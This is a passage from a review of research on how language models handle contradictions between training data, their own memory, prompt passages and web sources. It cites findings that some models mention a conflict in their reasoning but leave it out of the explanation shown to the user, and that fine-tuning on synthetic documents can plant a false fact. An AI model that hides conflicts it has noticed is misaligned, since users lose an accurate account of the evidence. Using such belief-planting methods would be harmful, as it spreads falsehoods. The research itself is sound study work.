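### Why compression remains only a possible explanation

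These experiments began with an idea about compression. Lowering the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to finding a shorter code for the training data. Correct solutions follow a few rules that apply to every problem, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one. A coherent false rule is as compact as the true one, so compressing the data would not favour the truth. The main results fit this idea, but the idea also implies that a more complicated false rule should be easier to reject. Krestnikov designed two experiments to test this, and neither supported it.

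The first used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the smallest model's pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, and an earlier version of the paper presented this as strong evidence for compression. But the aggregate share only changed from 47.9% to 47.8%, and it fell to 38.7% with ten rules. Mass splitting had caused the apparent effect, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

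The other experiment kept a single false rule but made it longer. The rule added a number from a fixed table of 1 to 64 entries to the first product in each calculation. As the table grew, the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared with only the error that appeared in training, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with every error the table could produce. A model that hasn't learned a long table spreads its probability over many entries, so the single error looks unlikely.

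A one-entry table is a coherent rule, but the correct solution stayed above 50% against it at every size. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the result. So coherence alone doesn't determine whether a false rule competes equally with the correct solution.

Predictability fits the results better. A further experiment used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each problem had about 17 possible errors, and the researcher varied how one was chosen for the training data. In the easiest case, a single visible digit in the problem determined the error, so a model could learn to predict it. The table shows the correct solution's aggregate share on new problems.

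| How the training data selected the error | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation the models did not learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three digits (two smaller models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one coherent rule, with only one possible error | 49.3–50.7% |

The more easily a model could predict the error, the less probability it gave to the correct solution. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution had about 43% of the probability, the selected error about 24%, and the other errors the remaining third. A share below 50% for the correct solution therefore doesn't prove that the models came to favour the selected error. They may have been less sure of the arithmetic, which the experiment can't rule out because the training sets contained different problems and Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities.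 Predictable errors are also easier to compress, so the result is consistent with the compression idea but doesn't confirm it.

A test on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs extends the finding about coherent errors beyond mathematics. One set of false paragraphs consistently replaced each name with another, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the true paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from frequency matching. When the replacements were random, pair accuracy was about 70%, but this number can't be interpreted because so many false paragraphs were possible that frequency matching alone would have given nearly 100%. Consistent errors may be harder for training to filter out than random ones, but only the mathematical experiments support that comparison.

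### Source and style as cues

In the mathematical experiments, correct and wrong solutions looked alike. Web text offers other cues, though often no label for its source. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), language models usually learn from documents stripped of source labels, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial style.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, measured the effect of style with biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, they wrote five texts in one style and five in another that gave a different birth date, university and employer. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on these texts, then checked which version it assigned a higher probability. The model favoured newspaper style over novel style on 63.9% of test statements and over social media style on 60.7%, and it favoured correct spelling over poor spelling on 59.5%. It had no clear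 preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3%). Each version gave one value for each fact and appeared equally often, so mass splitting doesn't explain these results.

Similar wording doesn't explain these preferences either. When the test statements were written in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper version 64.8% of the time. But it also learned newspaper texts faster when no other text contradicted them, so the preference may come partly from ease of learning.

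Li and colleagues propose that models favour a style because texts in that style have agreed with most other texts. To test this, they introduced invented newspapers. For some of the people described, other texts supported one newspaper more often than its rival. For the rest, the two newspapers disagreed and no other text settled the matter. The model learned to favour the usually supported newspaper even in the unsettled cases. The same method could remove the preference for newspaper style over novel style, or reverse it when nine texts out of ten supported the novels. Models can therefore learn from agreement which cue to follow, but a source that repeats a popular falsehood would gain credibility in the same way.

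Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model could learn which definitions to trust from meaningless tags instead of style. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Definitions with one random tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with another never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with no questions attached. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second round of training rewarded treating the tags differently.

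The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can treat two sources differently than that they have a general ability to judge reliability.

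In a more recent study, *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on as many as 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false fact, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They rewrote the documents to mention well-known institutions, fictional ones or none, and found no difference in how fully the models adopted the falsehood. On some tests, replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect of the training. Stating the false fact directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered much more than these signs of credibility.

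This doesn't necessarily contradict the two earlier studies. In their experiments, a newspaper's name or a random tag helped predict which texts would agree with others. All the documents about cakes agreed, so learning to distinguish their sources would not have helped the model predict the text. The cake experiment also set new documents against the model's existing knowledge, whereas the invented biographies contradicted only each other. *Where Knowledge Collides* trains a model on similar conflicting biographies, but its aim is to trace the two versions inside the network.

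Keeping source information in the training data can also help a model choose between answers that are each right in different places. *MAPLE* (2026) trains models on news with the web addresses left in, which identify the outlet and often the country. It finds a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose answer depends on where they are asked. This result does not show that the models can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one.

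### What small models can show about frontier models

An experimenter who trains a small model from scratch knows every text it has seen and can calculate exactly what frequency matching predicts. Nobody can do this for frontier models, the largest and most capable systems, because their training data contains unknown numbers of copies, paraphrases and partial contradictions. Experiments with small models show that learning to predict text doesn't by itself guarantee a preference for the truth, and that a researcher can mistake mass splitting for such a preference.

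The size of the preference in much larger models is uncertain. With random errors, it stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percentage points in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, but these models saw less than half of the available training text. Architecture may also matter. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design, similar to GPT-2, had an aggregate share of 51.2%, compared with 56.8% for a model of about the same size with a newer design.

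Broader training data could also expose a false rule that is consistent only within its own subject. Krestnikov added steps to some problems to check a result against another area of mathematics. This raised the smallest model's pair accuracy against coherent errors from 47.2% to 70.9%, but the experiment did not measure the aggregate share. Frontier models learn from many subjects, so a false rule in one could conflict with what they learn from another. Later training, written reasoning and web searches can also change their answers. The 59% share in the mathematical experiment therefore does not estimate how often a frontier model would resolve a real disagreement correctly.

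## Prompt experiments: text that contradicts memory or other text

Anyone can ask a trained model a question, show it a passage that contradicts its answer, and ask again, even without knowing the model's training data. These experiments show which answer the model gives under particular conditions, but not what in its training led it to give that answer.

### Measuring which answer wins

In the standard design, the researcher first asks a question without any supporting text and records the model's answer. The researcher then writes a passage that supports a different answer, puts it in the prompt and repeats the question. The usual summary is the memorisation ratio:

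memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + answers from the passage).

If a model keeps its original answer to 20 questions out of 100, gives the passage's answer to 60 and some other answer to the remaining 20, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%. A model that gave 1 original answer, 3 from the passage and 96 others would also score 25%, so the ratio doesn't show how often a model gives neither answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) adds that the ratio is uninformative for questions whose original answer the model may never have learned.

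### How the passage is written and what accompanies it

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created contradictions by swapping names in passages. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan, instead of Germany, in 1917. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a language model, to answer questions from retrieved passages, then tested them with altered passages on questions they had answered correctly with the unaltered text. After training on questions people had typed into a search engine, the model kept its original answer in up to 20% of cases. After training on questions about news articles, it did so in up to 75%. On familiar questions, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% in the largest, with 11 billion.

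Some of this reliance on memory came from training. Models trained with less relevant passages later relied more on memory, while those trained with passages that always contained the answer rarely did. The conflict also tended to lower the model's confidence. On questions from its training data, the model was more confident with the original passage than with the altered one 74% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

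A name swap, however, leaves clues to the original answer. A passage that calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there still points to Washington, D.C. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore had ChatGPT write a new, fluent passage supporting each false answer. They tested eight models with both kinds of passage, and the models could choose their memory answer, the passage's answer or "uncertain". The models often kept their memory answers after a name swap, but mostly gave them up after reading ChatGPT's passages.

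The outcome changed again when the prompt also contained passages that supported the model's memory. The table shows the memorisation ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

| Passages for memory : against memory | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 : 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 : 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
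| 2 : 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

Xie and colleagues call the preference for evidence that fits memory a confirmation bias, but an ideal reader would also return to its memory answer if two equally strong, independent passages cancelled out, because it would be left with its earlier belief. The rise from 1 : 1 to 2 : 2 is harder to justify, because the balance of evidence stayed the same. There was no such rise on a second dataset, made up of true-or-false questions, where the same change left ChatGPT at about 50% and GPT-4 at about 73%.

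A model can drop its memory answer without accepting what a passage says. When given a single irrelevant passage, ChatGPT kept its memory answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time.

### What the task asks for

Most of these experiments assume that the model should answer from the passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the underlying knowledge the same and varied the task. They started with questions that have at least two acceptable answers and selected those that a model answered the same way across different wordings. Each passage contradicting the model's answer was either plausible or implausible. If a model answers that boulders carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one might attribute them to a dance party.

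Copying a sentence from the passage was easy whatever the passage contained. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory and ignore the passage, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 percentage points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. In both tasks, it therefore used the source it should have ignored.

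The fall to 33.7% measures how far a believable text can override an instruction. It does not measure a loss of truthfulness, since the plausible passages supported answers that were also acceptable. Sun and colleagues made the instructions stronger or weaker, which changed the scores but not the order of the three conditions.

### Three regimes, and whether they reconcile the findings

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagreed because they put models in three different situations, or regimes. If the prompt contains only a contradicting document, the document's quality matters most. If the model's own answer is also an option, the outcome depends mainly on how well the model knows the fact. If the instructions specify which source to use, those instructions determine the outcome.

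He tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, each paired with a one-sentence document such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". He let the model answer first, then presented the document as a new source that disagreed. The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer. The last column covers 100 of the questions and leaves out responses that matched neither source.

| Model | Document alone | After answering first: obscure facts | After answering first: well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
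|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the instructions were to use only the document, all five models followed it 100% of the time.

The effect of fame comes from a regression on the logarithm of a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. When a model had answered first, each increase in views by a factor of about 2.7 lowered the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%. For a model that follows the document 95% of the time, that would be a drop to between 92% and 93%. Over the full range of fame, these drops add up to the gaps in the table. The effect is doubtful for Gemini, where it was no longer significant once the analysis counted responses that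 matched neither source.

The framework is meant to resolve four contradictions in the literature, with mixed success. The first is that the models Longpre and colleagues tested tended to keep their memorized answers when a passage contradicted them, while those Xie and colleagues tested tended to adopt the passage's answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the coherence of the passages. He didn't vary coherence himself, so the best evidence for this explanation is a comparison that Xie and colleagues had already made on the same models. His own results complicate the explanation, since a sentence with no supporting detail overrode memory almost every time. Perhaps a passage doesn't need to be convincing as long as nothing in it casts doubt on its claim. The models also differed, as a T5 fine-tuned on one dataset is a very different system from ChatGPT.

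The second contradiction is that models are receptive when given one source but stubborn when given several. The work cited for one side carries the identifier of Xie and colleagues' paper, so both results come from the same experiments, not from conflicting studies. The regime that is supposed to explain the stubborn result also combines two set-ups: a supporting passage, which adds evidence, and an earlier answer by the model, which only commits it to a position.

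The third concerns the number of passages. According to the framework, models answer from the passages instead of memory when a large number of passages agree. This is broadly right, but in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models still gave 2% to 15% of their answers from memory after the researchers had altered every passage.

The last contradiction is about the task. The experiments show that instructions can reverse the outcome, but they don't always decide it. GPT-5.2 lost 31 points on passage-only tasks, which doesn't fit with perfect obedience, though those passages were longer and deliberately implausible. DeepSeek V3 followed the document more often when told to use its own knowledge than when it had simply answered first, even when responses that matched neither source are counted (63% against 53%).

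The regimes also overlap. Llama 4 Maverick followed a document that stood alone for 94.7% of obscure facts but only 72.0% of well-known ones, although fame should hardly matter in that case. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* that models shifted towards memory for popular subjects when all the evidence contradicted it. The regimes are therefore useful for deciding which experiments are comparable, but less reliable for predicting what a given model will do. A proposed mechanism with separate memory heads and context heads has a similar problem, because *Memory vs. Context?* cites evidence that these heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

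Researchers also disagree about whether models keep false memories more often than true ones. On one set of questions, Jin and colleagues found that ChatGPT kept 50.7% of its wrong answers when shown correct evidence, but only 18.1% of its right answers when shown false evidence. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. Jeripity Venkata found the reverse in Llama 4 Maverick, which adopted a contradicting document's answer 83.0% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference. ChatGPT wrote the false passages used in Jin and colleagues' experiment, so they may have been unusually persuasive to it.

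### Passage against passage

When passages contradict each other, models tend to favour the answer that more passages support. Jin and colleagues found this by giving LLaMA 2 7B between 5 and 20 passages and varying the ratio of true to misleading ones from 2:0 to 0:2. When there were equal numbers of true and misleading passages, most of the eight models they tested drew slightly more of their wording from the misleading ones.

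The same study found confirmation bias. The model chose a side more often when that side's passages came from the model's memory, whether the memory was right or wrong. But the model had also written those passages, and *Format as a Prior* (2025) cites evidence that models prefer text they generated to retrieved text, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of agreement with memory from the effect of familiar wording.

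Models don't reliably distinguish independent passages from copies, which add no evidence. Sun and colleagues found that models relied on a contradicting passage about as much when it was repeated as when it came with a written explanation of why it was right. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models prefer sources with a reputation for credibility, but that repeating a less credible source's claim can reverse this preference, and that instructions in the prompt don't fully prevent the reversal. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes similar results from experiments that hide contradictory statements in a long text.

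### Text against numbers

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) used invented data so that models could not answer from memory. Each item describes a risk level that changes from minute to minute, and the model must predict whether the next value will be above or below 0.5. The evidence is a series of up to 16 readings, a written summary without figures, or a forecast from an external tool. Two sources point to opposite answers, and exactly one is right. The researchers ran 2,000 items in each of four settings on seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They determined each choice from the probabilities of the answer letters, so random sampling did not affect the results.

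| What varied | Which source was right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of evidence only | Text in half the items, numbers in the other half | Qwen3 models favoured numbers, and larger ones scored below 50% when the text was right; Llama and Mistral leaned more towards text |
| Recency | The source covering the later period | The most consistent success across models |
| Reliability | The source without missing or corrupted data | Larger losses of accuracy than for recency in most models |
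| Origin | The observations, against a tool's forecast | The worst failures: Qwen3 and Gemma often scored near 0% when the observations came first, while Llama and Mistral often stayed fairly accurate |

Almost all the models were highly accurate when they saw only the correct source, so their lower accuracy on conflicting sources comes mainly from choosing the wrong one. When only the type of evidence varied, nothing in the prompt indicated which source was right, so no policy for choosing between them could average more than 50% across the two halves. A score below 50% on one half therefore shows a preference for one type of evidence rather than a mistake in reasoning.

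The reliability test has a weakness too. The researchers made a series unreliable by deleting half its readings, but missing readings don't make the remaining ones wrong. A careful reader might still trust eight precise measurements over a vague summary. In the forecast test, the researchers stated in the prompt that the tool had analysed the same observations, so its forecast added no new data. But they did not mention that the tool was always wrong, and a user might reasonably expect a forecasting tool to forecast better than a language model. The near-zero scores do show that a single explicit number can override observations that the model interprets correctly without that number.

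Trivial changes to the prompt also affected accuracy on conflicting items. Reordering the answer options or changing which letter stood for "high" shifted one Qwen3 model's accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 3 points for Gemma.

### Rules that recur, and rules that depend on the model

Repetition has the most consistent effect. It affects both old and recent models, whether a passage conflicts with memory or with another passage, and it can outweigh the credibility of the source. Models also tend to give answers that agree with memory. This tendency is usually stronger for well-known facts, although an instruction or a plausible passage can override it.

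The evidence that models prefer specific claims is less direct. Models gave great weight to exact forecasts and to explanations, both of which answer the question more directly than the evidence they opposed. But no experiment here isolated specificity, and bare one-sentence documents also succeeded, which suggests that detail isn't necessary.

The order of sources affects most models, but whether the earlier or later source has more influence varies. In the experiments with text and numbers, the later source had more influence. Yang and colleagues found that when passages conflicted, models, including closed-source systems, relied too heavily on earlier evidence. The models tested by Xie and colleagues differed even on identical questions. When the passage supporting the model's memory moved from first place to second, Llama 2 7B's memorisation ratio rose from 33.3% to 82.8%, while ChatGPT's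 fell from 46.7% to 40.1% and GPT-4's barely changed. Models also differ in whether they favour text or numbers, how much they rely on tools and how closely they follow instructions.

### Conflicts that never reach the answer

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, examined whether five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, told the user about the conflict, which counting the winning answers doesn't show. For their own test items, they used 86 professional-level questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help, and generated documents that supported a wrong answer.

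In multiple-choice tests on these and two older sets of questions, the models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Responses that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models noted the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning than in the explanation shown to the user, so some explanations left out a conflict the model had already identified.

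The researchers then embedded the documents in realistic writing tasks. As the false claims became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. Users therefore got the fewest warnings about the errors they were least likely to notice. The models, not subject experts, rated how plausible the claims were, so the exact relationship might differ for human readers.

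### Constructed conflicts and the missing human comparison

Researchers build the conflicts in these experiments, so they know which side is right and can change one feature at a time. But these conflicts are cleaner than natural ones. Two real web pages may disagree because they are from different years or define a term differently, and the contradiction may be less direct than in a passage ChatGPT wrote to create one.

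A model used to grade these experiments can be subject to the same effect they are meant to measure. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and human annotators mark 50 answers against an answer key. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.90 between the humans but 0.79 between the humans and GPT-4o, which sometimes rejected an answer that matched the passage because it contradicted GPT-4o's own knowledge.

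Most of the studies also have no human control group. The closest is a quality check by Longpre and colleagues, who read 80 to 100 of their altered passages and identified the substituted answer in 82% of cases, compared with 91% for the right answer in the original passages. They only had to find the answer in the text, not decide whether to believe it. A memorisation ratio of 4% or 60% can't show whether a model is more or less likely than a person to keep its original answer unless people who already hold a belief read the same contradicting passage and answer the same question.

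## Real web documents that disagree

Web pages may disagree because they come from different years, define a term differently, give different amounts of detail, or express different opinions. The right answer depends on the kind of disagreement.

### Types of disagreement and the answers they call for

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with an average of nine Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently recorded how the results for each question disagreed, then agreed on a final decision, which a third annotator reviewed. The researchers also specified what a good answer should do in each case.

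| Relationship between the pages | Questions | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | One direct answer, without added doubt |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | A combined answer that isn't framed as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | A neutral summary of each side |
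| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | The latest figure, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The correct date only |

Misinformation, which many constructed experiments imitate, was the rarest type. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines rank unreliable pages lower. But the researchers selected their questions from datasets likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each type is on the web.

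Some apparent conflicts disappear when the full pages are read. Search previews for "When did Toyota first come?" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the pages show that these dates refer to different events in Toyota's history. Differences in the level of detail are harder to classify. Cattan and colleagues treat "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" as the same answer, but Yang and colleagues count different levels of detail as a type of conflict and expect the answer to explain how they fit together.

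Cattan and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the questions and search results without mentioning conflicts. The models gave the expected kind of answer 59% to 68% of the time. When a question had one correct answer, they included it about 90% of the time, so they had more trouble presenting the evidence than finding the fact.

Conflicting opinions caused the most difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning turned on, gave the expected kind of answer to 83% of questions with compatible answers but only 36% of those with conflicting opinions. The 36% rose to 88% when the researchers told the model which type of conflict it faced, so it could write a balanced summary but often didn't without that information. It also made the opposite mistake, expressing doubt when the pages agreed or when only the latest figure mattered. A blanket instruction to be cautious could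 make this unnecessary doubt more common.

Commercial search products also give one-sided answers. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited them with debate questions and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. Even in "deep research" modes, which search in several steps and write long reports, 54.7% of GPT-5's answers were one-sided, as were 63.1% of YouChat's and 94.8% of Copilot's. The test is lenient, since one opposing statement is enough to pass. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) adds that Gemini and Google's AI Overviews sometimes took a side on questions such as whether to restrict meat consumption, even when both sides appeared later in the response.

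### An example: aspartame and cancer

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, use the question "is aspartame linked to cancer". A Medical News Today page, which they label "yes", describes a large observational study that found a 13% higher risk of cancer in people who consumed large amounts of artificial sweeteners. It also quotes a biology professor who considers the evidence from animal studies strong. A 2023 Reuters report, labelled "no", says regulators around the world allow aspartame. It quotes industry groups criticising a plan by the World Health Organization's cancer agency to list aspartame as possibly carcinogenic.

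A model could answer confidently, "No, aspartame is not linked to cancer." An answer that reports the disagreement might read, "Observational research has found a slightly higher risk of cancer in people who consume a lot of artificial sweeteners, including aspartame, but has not shown that aspartame is the cause. Regulators allow its use."

The longer answer also shows that the two pages disagree less about whether there is a statistical link than about what that link means. The Reuters report describes a French study that found a higher risk, but adds that the study could not prove aspartame was responsible. The label "no" fits the Reuters report only if "linked to" means "a cause of".

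### Counting disputed claims

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a way to measure whether an answer takes such disagreements into account. A language model first splits the answer into separate claims. It then compares each claim with each document and decides whether the document supports it, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is disputed if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method produces two scores, and lower is better for both:

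ConflictScore-Count = disputed claims / all claims

ConflictScore-Ratio = the average over all claims of contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents).

The confident answer about aspartame makes one claim. If the Reuters report supports it and the Medical News Today page contradicts it, the scores are 1 and 0.5. A document that supports only part of a qualified claim counts as supporting it, so if the model treats the longer answer as one claim, both pages support it and both scores are 0. But the model might treat each of its three sentences as a separate claim and label the professor's remarks as contradicting the second. The same answer would then score 0.33 and 0.17.

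Liu and colleagues used the method on 100 subjects for which real web pages disagreed. They gave the pages to three models and asked each for a three-paragraph report. When the models had no instructions about conflicts, 51% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims were disputed, as were 53% of GPT-5.4 Nano's and 54% of Qwen3-32B's. Asking the models to hedge and acknowledge other views lowered these figures by only 1 to 2 percentage points. More detailed instructions did not reliably help, and Qwen3's figure rose to 56%.

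A balanced report that says "one source reports X, another reports Y" can still yield two disputed claims once the model splits it into claims, so these figures don't mean that the models presented half of their claims as settled. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why the detailed instructions didn't help. The models seem to have sided mostly with the majority of pages. GPT-5.4 Mini's ConflictScore-Ratio was 0.146, and dividing this by its share of disputed claims shows that, on average, at most about 28% of the relevant pages contradicted a disputed claim. The method gives every page the same weight, so ignoring a conspiracy website counts against an answer as much as ignoring a medical authority.

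The researchers then tested whether feedback about conflicts improves answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with two answer options and ten Google results for each question. Each model answered, checked its own answer with ConflictScore and, if it found a conflict, reconsidered. For comparison, they also had each model answer just once, after warning it to watch for contradictions. The last two columns cover only the questions with a detected conflict.

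| Model | Accuracy without warning | With warning | After revision | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 37 of 50 | 5 of 171 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 16 of 43 | 8 of 207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 25 of 39 | 7 of 182 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 20 of 41 | 3 of 184 |

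Revision corrected many more answers than it made wrong, but its advantage over a simple warning was only about 1 to 2 points. The revising models had a second attempt and the warned models didn't, so some of the gain may come from answering again rather than from the information about conflicts. In one failure, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several pages said that chewing it was illegal too. The test required one correct choice, so it can't show whether feedback makes models better at reporting real disagreement.

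### How evenly a summary uses its sources

For conflicts that call for a summary of every side, Yang and colleagues' balance score is a normalised Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. If the passages' shares of a summary, sorted from smallest to largest, are p_1 to p_n, the score is

[(1 − n)p_1 + (3 − n)p_2 + … + (n − 1)p_n] / (n − 1).

For three passages with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, the score is (−2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.5. The table shows scores multiplied by 100, and lower scores mean more even use of the passages.

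| Model | Same name | Level of detail | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |

With two passages, a score of 30 would mean a split of 65% to 35%. No model was the most balanced on all three types. Summaries could be accurate without being balanced. On differing perspectives, the passages supported 92.5% of the claims in gpt-oss-20b's summaries, the highest share of any model, but its balance score was among the worst.

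Much of the imbalance came from the models' reliance on earlier passages. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries about things with the same name, the first passage contributed 69% on average, compared with an even share of about a third. Whichever passage came first still contributed 59% after the researchers shuffled them, so content can't fully explain the first passage's influence.

To check the automatic score, two people and GPT-5 rated how much each passage contributed to 108 summaries by three of the models. The people and GPT-5 both ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the most balanced and Llama 3.1 8B as the least, which agrees with the automatic score apart from one tie. They disagreed about which types of conflict were summarised most evenly. Averaged over the three models, the human ratings gave a score of 14 for differing perspectives, the most even of any type, and 19 for levels of detail, while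 GPT-5's ratings gave 19 and 14. With only about 12 summaries for each model and type, this reversal may be partly chance. Still, the automatic scores are better evidence about which models are more balanced than about which conflicts are harder to summarise fairly.

Some of these conflicts are also artificial. GPT-5 generated part of the material for 30% of the dataset, and some of the source datasets were already synthetic. One question about outdated information relies on a news article dated 2038.

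### What makes a page persuasive

When two real web pages disagree, some features of their text affect a model's choice more than others. Wan and colleagues gave models from 2023 a controversial question with one page supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told them to answer using only the text. The researchers measured each page's win rate, the share of pairings in which the model chose that page's answer. They then edited the pages and compared the effect on win rate with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

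Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective generally had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. An added opening sentence that identified the question as the text's topic raised the win rate substantially. Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that matter to people.

The researchers took their evidence about people from earlier studies, including one with more than 2,500 participants. According to those studies, people check facts, consider the source, examine the arguments and compare a page with what they already know. The models could not use several of these cues, because the researchers removed web addresses, dates and layout and told the models not to rely on their own knowledge. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) add in *MILLSTONE* that the questions were not neutrally worded, which could have influenced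 the answers.

Triedman and Shmatikov tested models on 107 contested issues, using neutral wording and human-written arguments. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time when given no arguments. On many issues, authoritative arguments for the other side changed the answer. The side a model takes may therefore depend on which pages its search finds.

Scientific style now seems to influence models more than it did in 2024. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models workplace conversations in which four sources disagreed about a number. A source that disagreed with the other three had little influence if it only stated its estimate, but a great deal if it described a plausible method. Adding statistics increased its influence further, and impossible statistics had about 74% of the effect of valid ones. In one scenario, a survey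 of 2,400 customers reported a confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, when it should have been 3 to 4 points. All six models nearly always detected this error when they reviewed the claim alone. The conversations were constructed and called for an estimate instead of a yes or no, so newer models may not be the only reason the results differ from those of 2024.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) reports a similar gap between recognising a cue and using it. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol could both identify which of two sources had been more accurate in the past. When the researchers swapped the sources' track records, GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time, while Qwen's overall choices didn't change.

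None of these three follow-up studies tested people on the same material. If they had, the participants might not have behaved as people say they do. Pradhan and Goley cite an experiment in which meaningless equations made research seem better to non-experts. A direct comparison would be simple to run. *Whose Facts Win?* describes early credibility research that asked people which version of a story they believed when newspapers, radio and television gave conflicting reports.

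### When a model is the judge

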